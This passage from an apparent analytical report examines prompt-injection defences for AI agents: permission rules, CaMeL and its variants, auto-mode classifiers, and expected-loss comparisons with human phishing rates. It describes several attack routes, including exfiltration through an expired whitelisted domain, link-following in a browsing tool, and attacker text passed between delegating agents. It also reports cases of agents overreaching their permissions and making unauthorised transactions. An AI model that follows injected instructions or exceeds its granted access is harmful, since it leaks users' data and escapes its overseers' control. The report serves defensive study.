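| Email assistant | Handles known senders, but misses a new client's first message | Can't read the mailbox, so it has almost no use | Summarises and drafts, but the user has to press send |
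| Ticket handler | Can't read the tickets | Answers general questions, but can't look up an order | Proposes a reply or refund for staff to approve |
| Chart summariser | Leaves out patients' messages and outside letters | Can't read the chart | Still writes summaries |

Meta suggests that the email assistant accept mail only from trusted senders, or send mail to untrusted recipients only after the user has checked the draft. Limiting the senders can still let in untrusted text, since a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's email.

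The ticket handler is the hardest of the three to restrict. Its replies go to whoever wrote the ticket, so a reply to an attacker can leak private data. Instead of removing the agent's access to private data, a company could limit it by having software fetch only the account of the customer who opened the ticket. A hijacked agent could then reveal to customers only their own data, provided the company had verified their identity.

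Another option is to remove the customer's words before the agent writes its answer. In Willison's example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search and drops the customer's message before returning the results. This suits routine enquiries better than complaints, where the reply has to address what the customer wrote.

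The chart summariser loses little by following both rules, because it never needed to send or change anything. But neither rule ensures that its summary is accurate. Meta says its rule isn't sufficient against "lower consequence" results of an injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. The label "lower consequence" doesn't fit a hospital, where a summary that omits an allergy could kill a patient.

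### Closing the ways out

Of Willison's three ingredients, the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove without making the assistant much less useful. But developers often overlook a route by which data can leave, as several cases in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* show.

In September 2025, researchers extracted customer data from an AI agent made by Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. They submitted their text through a web form for sales enquiries. Salesforce let its pages load images only from approved web addresses, but one of those addresses had expired, and the researchers registered it.

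Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with the tool that lets Claude open web pages. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

OpenAI offers this kind of restriction as a setting called Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, but OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, says the mode is meant for people at higher risk and that they lose some functions by using it. Willison approves of it because it doesn't rely on an AI model to judge whether a request is safe. He also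 infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

### How CaMeL works

The permission rules apply to a whole agent, so once it has read a stranger's text, everything it can do is suspect. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL, which instead separates the part of the agent that plans from the part that reads untrusted text.

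Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL would handle it like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder there.
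2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never receives the email's text.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only an email address.
4. The interpreter tags that address with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the email gets a tag too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If the address isn't a trusted one, the software can ask the user.

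If an attacker wrote the email, an instruction to delete the mailbox would do nothing, because the program has no deletion step and the model that reads the email can't call tools. If the email gave a false address for Bob, only the rule in step 5 would stop the reminder from going there. Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, but his version lacked the tags and rules, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker.

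The main guarantee, which researchers call control-flow integrity, is that the agent can follow only a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new branch, however cleverly an attacker words it.

The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy. If a doctor pastes a referral letter into the request, the planning model reads the letter and is no longer separated from untrusted text.

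### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated bank, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks. They tested it with the data rules on and with only the fixed plan. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Version of CaMeL | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
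|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Fixed plan only | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Fixed plan and data rules | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Fixed plan and data rules | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan stopped most of the attacks. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack required an action that no sensible plan for the task would contain. The data rules stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. They would probably matter more against an attacker who had studied the plan and targeted the data passing through it.

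Some of that loss seems avoidable. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planning model can mark certain outside data as acceptable before the agent reads any of it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Both failures involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was also of this kind, and Debenedetti and colleagues treat it as outside the threats CaMeL addresses. A data rule can block or allow all payments based on a file, but it can't distinguish real bills from false ones.

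### When one agent instructs another

None of those tests compared CaMeL with an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues made that comparison in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), using a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to others. They found that giving every agent its own CaMeL was not quite enough.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an attacker's text. The coordinating agent had the result summarised and passed the summary to a third agent with an instruction to send it. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the attacker's text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

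Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The receiving agent's planning model can read the instructions but not the data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that includes tool output. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
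|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

These tests did not use data rules, so the improvement came from fixing the plans in advance. Two older models account for most of the average in the first column. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the test was static. For the newest models, CaMeL's guarantee is a stronger argument for using it than these rates are.

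The drop in task completion also varied by model. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. More capable models seem to be better at writing a plan for material they can't read.

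### What a fixed plan leaves open

CaMeL does not prevent a falsified summary. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a chart, and an outsider's note in the chart distorts that summary. The note doesn't change the plan, which is still to read the chart and show the doctor a summary. The data rules don't block the distorted summary either, because the doctor is allowed to read everything in the chart.

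Outside text can also make the agent take the wrong branch of its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it must plan for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks.

The adapted agents kept up to 57 percent of leading models' performance. An attacker could still mislead them with a false element on the page. For example, an agent that planned to dismiss a cookie notice could be led to click an advertisement. Data rules are hard to apply here because a click can mean anything from logging in to deleting a file.

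CaMeL's tracking of data also has gaps. A program can reveal a secret by not doing something, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could miss such a leak because it adds tags only on the branch that runs. They wrote computer-checked proofs that their own system tracks data correctly, and CaMeL has no such proofs. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that writing the data rules and keeping them up to date is also a burden.

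CaMeL applies its rules one tool call at a time, so a job can fail after it has already changed something. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that checks every path through the plan before anything runs. If it finds a violation, the planning model receives the offending path and tries again. The check can also catch a plan that omits a required action, such as resolving or escalating an incident ticket before the job ends, but it can't detect facts missing from a summary.

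### Asking the user

Meta's rule and CaMeL both rely on the user to decide when software can't determine whether an action is safe, which helps only if the user reads the question before answering.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

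Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the request. They refused about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, so some real users don't see them.

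Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people are attentive when asked about the work itself. A finance assistant could ask only about a few serious actions, such as paying a new account, and point out that the account number came from an email.

An agent can also decide for itself when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra instructions for this, called a confirmation policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares results with and without the policy in realistic workplace applications. The table gives the percentage of tests that ended badly. The rate for a single kind of harm can exceed the overall rate, presumably because not every test gave the agent a chance to cause that kind.

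| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

These figures concern unintended actions in general, not prompt injection. OpenAI made the tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. The policy helped Sol a great deal but Astra only slightly, because Astra already made few such mistakes. The policy might help less against prompt injection, since an email that misleads the agent about what the user wants could also mislead it about whether to ask.

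### Checking actions automatically

Anthropic has replaced most permission requests in Claude Code with auto mode, which became the default on most plans in August 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files or web pages the agent has read. An outsider's text therefore can't influence the classifier directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so a hijacked agent can't argue for its action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for permission.

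In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

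Keeping outside text away from the classifier can also hide where data came from. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the account number came from the company's supplier list or from a stranger's email, information that CaMeL's tags record.

No attack succeeded against auto mode in an outside test that Anthropic commissioned in July. In late August, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported an attack found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80 percent of the time. In a few runs, auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to stop the harmful code. The attack shows that auto mode can't offer the kind of guarantee that removing a tool does, but the 80 percent figure applies to one attack by an expert and doesn't estimate how often attacks in general succeed.

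### Whether restrictions defeat the purpose

People use agents to get work done without supervising it, and each restriction hands some of that work back to them. CaMeL's results on the simulated bank support this objection, as do those of TypeGuard, a similar system cited by Garby and colleagues. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 workplace chat tasks without its rules and eight with them. Meta admits that its rule is a poor fit for some useful agents, such as those that run in the background with nobody to approve their actions.

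Coding agents are especially hard to restrict because they often need to read strangers' code, use private files and run commands. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests, though the keenest users may have been the first to adopt it.

Many jobs that involve records need much less. An agent that sorts tickets only needs to read one ticket and choose a label from a fixed list. An assistant that reports urgent email doesn't need to mark messages as read. If the assistant had lacked that ability, the attack on the contract deadline could still have kept the deadline out of the summary, but the message would have stayed unread in the inbox, where the user might have noticed it.

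The benchmarks probably overstate how much these limits would hinder an assistant in jobs like these. Strict data rules block some of the simulated bank's tasks because those tasks require the agent to act on a document's contents, such as by paying a bill, which a chart summariser never has to do.

The objection is therefore strong for general-purpose assistants, whose developers can't predict what users will ask for. It is much weaker for a job that an organisation repeats thousands of times, because the organisation can work out once which permissions the job needs. However, the organisation may find it easier to use a general assistant that already has access to everything, and then it takes on risks that the job doesn't require.

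If an agent needs broad access, its owner can make that access less useful to an attacker. Willison recommends giving coding agents keys only to accounts that are separate from the live product and have strict spending limits. An attacker who steals such a key can run up a small bill but can't reach customers' data.

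## Whether a remaining failure rate is tolerable

Restrictions reduce the harm a successful attack can do, but some attacks will still succeed. An organisation therefore has to decide how many successful attacks it can accept, and how much harm from each.

### What critics, developers and security agencies accept

Two days before Anthropic announced its Chrome pilot, Willison wrote that he expected the idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 11.2 percent with the pilot's new safeguards on, which he called "catastrophic". He doubted that releasing such a product could be a good idea without "100% reliable protection". He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risk, although the pilot's default settings relied on them to do so.

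Willison's demand for full reliability, taken literally, would rule out almost every agent, since none has perfect protection. His later advice was narrower. In August 2026 he agreed with Rehberger that an agent that might attract an attacker is safe only in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and websites a program can reach. An attack inside a sandbox can succeed without doing much damage, so his demand seems to apply to agents whose mistakes would affect something valuable.

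Anthropic has approached the question in stages, with a small pilot, a wider release at a failure rate of about 1 percent, and a general release in August 2026 at 0.3 percent or less. It said its defences gave it the confidence to make the general release. Willison's argument omits one advantage of a gradual release, that Anthropic trains later models partly on attacks it finds by monitoring real use. However, early users bear more of the risk for improvements that benefit later users more.

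OpenAI wants people to be able to trust its browser agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". That standard does not require perfection. OpenAI expects that finding and fixing attacks quickly will make them increasingly difficult and costly for attackers.

Anthropic says on its help page for the Chrome extension that the risk "is not zero". It strongly warns against using the extension for financial accounts, legal documents, health information or work accounts that hold sensitive company data, and it gave pilot users similar advice. So Anthropic considers the rate low enough for a general release, but its advice implies that a doctor shouldn't use the extension on a patient's chart.

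The security agencies start by asking how much damage an attack could do. David C tells designers to imagine an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools and to ask what the worst result would be. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after careful design, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to consider lower-risk ways of handling repetitive tasks. It also suggests that they stop doing tasks of little value, which removes the risk while losing little.

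Everyone in this debate accepts that some attacks will succeed, but they disagree about whether a low enough success rate can justify giving an agent access to something valuable. Anthropic's staged release is based on the assumption that it can, at least for ordinary browsing, while Willison thinks it can't. The answer depends partly on how many attacks an agent will meet and how much harm each successful one would do.

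### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average harm an organisation should plan for over a period, such as a year. It is the product of four quantities:

records read × share carrying an attack × success rate × harm per success

Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation's agent reads 10,000 records a day and that one record in 100,000 carries an attack. The agent then reads 3.65 million records a year, about 36 of which carry attacks. If 11.2 percent of the attacks succeed, the organisation suffers about four successful attacks a year. If 0.3 percent succeed, it suffers about one every nine years.

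The success rates are assumptions too. They come from browser tests with different attackers, and neither test used this organisation's records.

The next table changes the share of records that carry an attack and keeps everything else the same.

| One attack in every | Attacks a year | Successes a year at 11.2 percent | Successes a year at 0.3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million records | 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
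| 100,000 records | 36.5 | 4.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 records | 3,650 | 409 | 11 |

The first row uses the rate at which Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks on GitHub. At that rate, an agent that fails 11.2 percent of the time suffers about as many successful attacks as an agent that fails 0.3 percent of the time but meets one attack in every 100,000 records. An organisation that does not know how often attackers write in its records is therefore about as uncertain how many attacks will succeed as one that does not know whether its agent performs like the 2025 pilot or the 2026 release.

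The harm per success can matter more than any of this. The invoices in the October 2026 fraud campaign were for around $88,000. If every success cost that much, the expected loss in the middle row would be about $360,000 a year at 11.2 percent and $9,600 at 0.3 percent. Many companies could accept the smaller loss. But if one success would expose every client's file at a law firm, 0.1 successes a year might be intolerable, because a single one might put the firm out of business.

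For the developer, the risk also adds up across all the organisations that use the agent. If 1,000 organisations used it in the same way, each with about 0.11 successful attacks a year, about 110 attacks would succeed every year. Dziemian and colleagues similarly say that the low success rates in their competition still represent a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day.

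An attacker who has picked a victim can keep trying after a failure, which the calculation so far has ignored. If each attempt independently succeeds 11.2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 45 percent after five attempts and 51 percent after six. At a success rate of 0.3 percent, it takes 231 attempts for that chance to pass 50 percent.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which probably overstates the attacker's chances, since repeated attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded less often than it predicts. But if the attacker has already practised on a copy of the product, the average success rate is a poor guide to the victim's risk.

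The four quantities also affect one another. Criminals repeat profitable attacks, so a high success rate would probably increase the share of records that carry them, especially records read by agents that can move money. OpenAI's plan to make attacks costly relies on the reverse effect, that less profitable attacks become less common. A company therefore can't safely use this year's attacks to estimate its losses after giving its agent more access next year, because the added access may attract more attacks.

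### How common attacks are

The largest count of prompt injections so far comes from the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many pages only discuss the subject, so they checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Their total of about 15,300 includes another 3,312 found through two search engines for internet-connected machines. Those searches looked specifically for injections, so only the 12,075 can be used to estimate how common injections are.

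One page in 124,000 is close to the one record in 100,000 assumed above, but it does little to support that assumption, because most of these injections were not attacks on a user by a stranger. Website operators had put about 81 percent of the 12,075 on their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues could give one injection more than one purpose. In the full set, they counted about 8,500 attempts to make an AI produce rubbish, about 4,100 to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 to expose automated visitors. Only 13 injections were attempts to extract information, and nine of those targeted the system's own instructions.

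Text that visitors added, such as comments, most closely resembles a stranger writing in somebody else's record. It accounted for 220 injections on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million. This rate is lower than the GitHub rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because many web pages have no place for visitors to write.

Private records differ from web pages in ways that could make attacks either more or less common:

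- A web page waits for whoever comes along, while an email goes to a chosen person. A fraudster can send the same attack to every finance department on a list.
- Mail systems filter out a great deal of malicious email before an assistant could read it. A web crawler collects pages without that protection.
- The crawl mostly missed pages behind a login, which Khodayari and colleagues note is where agents such as customer support assistants often work.
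- A search for known phrases misses injections written like ordinary business text, which are the ones OpenAI considers most effective. It also misses most other languages and any text inside an image.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often private records contain injections. A hospital's rate is probably far below one in 100,000, since nobody has publicly reported an attack on a real chart. A finance mailbox's rate could be much higher during an attack campaign and zero for the rest of the year.

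Many of the injections on the web were also weak. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models that had been asked to summarise the page. Closed commercial models followed the injection in five of 800 trials, and small open models did so in 50 of 1,200. These low rates help explain why so few victims are on public record. They are less useful as a forecast, since most of the injections were fixed text not adapted to a particular agent.

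The number of attacks may be growing quickly. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32 percent rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, they would triple in a year. David C points out that SQL injection attacks peaked only around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery, when many websites depended on databases and few protected them. A wave of breaches followed before better defaults became common, and David C fears the same will happen with prompt injection.

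### The comparison with human staff

An organisation that rejects an agent because attackers can fool it will often give the work to people, whom attackers can also fool. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of a large Californian health system in 2023. An employee failed by clicking the link. The failure rate ranged from 1.8 percent for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8 percent for one about holiday policy, and averaged about 12.7 percent over all the emails sent.

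An older study, *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* (Gordon, Wright and colleagues, 2019), reported a similar figure. Staff at six US health care institutions clicked on 14.2 percent of nearly three million simulated phishing emails.

On a rough comparison, Anthropic's pilot agent was about as easy to fool as a hospital employee, and its successors are much harder to fool. The comparison makes people look worse than they are, because a click is often only the first step of a phishing attack and a person may still stop before typing in a password, whereas Anthropic counted attacks that had achieved their goal. But it also makes agents look worse, because testers were trying to find attacks that worked, while some of the phishing emails were quite unconvincing. Both sets of tests also removed a protection, as the hospital told its mail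 filters to let the simulated emails through and Anthropic turned off the usual approvals.

People, like models, are more likely to fail at least once when an attacker keeps trying. In the first month, 9.7 percent of the employees in the Californian study clicked on a link. After eight months, 56 percent had done so at least once. The formula for independent attempts would predict about two thirds, so some employees were evidently harder to fool than others, just as models are harder to fool in some test scenarios than in others.

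A hospital can employ people who sometimes click phishing links because one click doesn't have to cause serious harm. Gordon and colleagues describe measures that make a stolen password less useful, such as also requiring a code from the employee's phone. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls a person would have in a similar job. The human comparison therefore supports accepting a given success rate only if the agent works within such limits.

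The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that companies can train people to resist scams, while only the developer can fix prompt injection. The evidence for training is weak, since trained employees in the Californian study failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The article's stronger complaint is that developers may be shifting responsibility to users, who can't repair the agent, when they suggest that agents will fall for tricks just as people do.

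#### One attack and many copies

Even the most effective phishing email in the Californian study failed to fool more than two thirds of its recipients. People who aren't fooled can also warn everyone else. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that staff reports made it possible to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with an acceptable amount of work.

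Copies of the same model vary little, and even different models share weaknesses. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. An attack that reaches 1,000 organisations using the same agent could therefore succeed at a large share of them on the same day, even if the average success rate is low. An insurer, or a government worried about hospitals, would care more about that possibility than about the average.

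An agent's developer can repair every copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff. In 2025, OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks, and the company then gave a newly trained model to all users of its browser agent. But the danger is greatest before anyone notices an attack, and that period could be long if the agent's answers look normal.

#### Speed

Although an agent can read in an hour what would take a clerk weeks, speed by itself doesn't change the number of successful attacks if both would eventually read the same records. But if the organisation uses the agent to read material that nobody read before, such as every message in an old shared mailbox, the first quantity in the expected loss rises, perhaps by more than the success rate has fallen.

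An agent's speed also leaves less time to intervene. After an employee gives away a password, the company may be able to change it before the thief logs in. But an agent might find a private file and send it out within the same job. A company can delay the actions that matter, for example by holding payments to new accounts overnight, without slowing the agent's reading.

#### People who have not accepted the risk

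Anthropic tells users on its help page that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf. This condition is reasonable when users risk only their own mailbox. But a patient whose diagnosis is missing from a summary, or a customer whose address leaks from a support ticket, has not agreed to it. Anthropic partly recognises this, since it also advises against using its browser extension on sites that contain other people's personal information.

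Patients don't individually approve a hospital's AI agents, but they don't approve the clerks who click on phishing emails either. They rely on the hospital to choose its staff and systems carefully and to answer for the results. The hospital can choose an agent on the same basis, provided it keeps that responsibility and doesn't leave the choice to individual doctors. The objection that patients haven't approved an agent is therefore strongest when employees bring the agent to work themselves.

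### Two standards of acceptable risk

Engineers and doctors have long had to decide when a risk they can't remove is acceptable. British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that this means an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Employers must therefore still take a precaution that costs a little more than the harm it prevents.

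Britain's Health and Safety Executive also regards some risks as too high whatever the benefit. Its guideline limit for the yearly risk of death is about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It treats a risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Medical device manufacturers use an international standard, ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable. It then reduces risks through safer design if possible, through protective measures if not, and through warnings as a last resort. If a risk is still too high and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, it may weigh the risk against the medical benefit. When nobody can estimate how likely a harm is, the manufacturer must list the possible consequences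 and judge the risk from those. It must also keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

Neither standard sets an acceptable attack success rate. Most assistants also fall outside both, although some clinical ones may count as medical devices, depending on the country. The standards are still a useful way to think about announcements such as Anthropic's, which give the attack success rate at each stage of the Chrome release but not the rate at which the company would have held the release back. Without a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether 1 percent met a requirement or was just the best result available.

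### An assistant that only reads

A chart summariser doesn't need to be able to send or change anything. Removing those abilities has almost no downside, so an "as low as reasonably practicable" test would plainly require it. The remaining risk is then a false or incomplete summary.

The 0.3 percent success rate comes from a browser test, so it is the wrong one to use here. Kearns's health-record application is a closer match. Even after its redesign, attacks through free-text fields changed the reported diagnosis in 22 of 30 attempts on small, cheap models. If a hospital system produced 10,000 reports a day and one chart in 100,000 carried such an attack, the system would issue about 27 false reports a year at that success rate. If one false report in 20 led to serious harm (another assumption), one or two patients would be seriously harmed each year.

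For an average patient, that is a risk of about 1 in 2.7 million per report. A patient with one or two reports a year would face a risk below the Health and Safety Executive's "broadly acceptable" level, even if every serious harm were a death. The risk would be lower still with a more realistic share of hostile charts.

That average is misleading, however, because an attacker chooses a victim, whereas an accident could happen to any patient. A patient whose relative stands to gain from a wrong diagnosis faces a much higher risk than 1 in 2.7 million, and everyone else faces almost none. The low average also depends on few people wanting to attack charts, which the hospital doesn't control.

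It therefore matters whether the hospital has taken simple precautions. Ordinary software could copy test results straight into the summary, as Kearns suggests, and could do the same for allergies and current drugs. Each statement in the summary could link to the note it came from. The hospital could also save what the assistant read. David C recommends this sort of logging, partly because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their failed attempts may appear in the logs before one succeeds.

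With those precautions, a summariser seems tolerable for many uses, such as preparing for a routine appointment with a doctor who will also look at the chart. It is harder to defend if the summary replaces the chart, as in a busy emergency department where nobody has time to open the original notes. A false summary would be much more likely to hurt someone there, even with the same software and the same success rate.

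### An agent that can send, pay or prescribe

The costs are easier to compare for an agent that pays invoices. Suppose a company deals with 500 new supplier accounts a year, and a clerk spends ten minutes checking each one by phoning the supplier on a known number. At $40 an hour, the checks cost about $3,300 a year. If there is one attack in every 100,000 records and each successful attack loses $88,000, the expected loss without the checks is about $9,600 a year, even at the low success rate of 0.3 percent. The checks would save more than they cost if they prevented more than about a third of that loss, so the company should keep them.

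If only one record in 3.3 million carried an attack, the expected loss would fall to about $290 a year. The checks would then cost more than ten times what they could save, and the company might fairly call that cost grossly disproportionate. But the phone calls also catch fraud aimed at human staff, so few companies would have reason to drop them.

The harm from sending messages is harder to estimate, since the value of a leaked document varies so much. Checking every email would make the agent much less useful. OpenAI uses a narrower check in ChatGPT, called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the assistant is about to pass something it learned in the conversation to a third party. It then shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transfer. Leaving out such a check is hard to justify, because it should rarely interrupt people. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail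 earlier because the model refuses.

The medical device approach applies most clearly to an agent that prescribes. Nobody knows how often an outsider will write in a chart to obtain or alter a prescription, so the hospital has to judge the risk by its consequences, which include death. The first choice is a safer design, such as the Utah pilot's restriction to renewals, with controlled drugs excluded. The second is a protective measure, such as a doctor's approval of each order. A warning that the agent can make mistakes is the weakest of the three because it relies on a busy reader to remember it.

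Within those limits, the worst an attacker could do is renew a drug the patient already takes. That could still be dangerous if the doctor had meant to stop the drug, but a pharmacist or the patient has some chance of noticing. A hospital that let the agent prescribe anything without review would be relying entirely on the model and its detectors. Even an attack success rate of 0.3 percent would be hard to justify there, because the hospital could easily have limited the agent to renewals.
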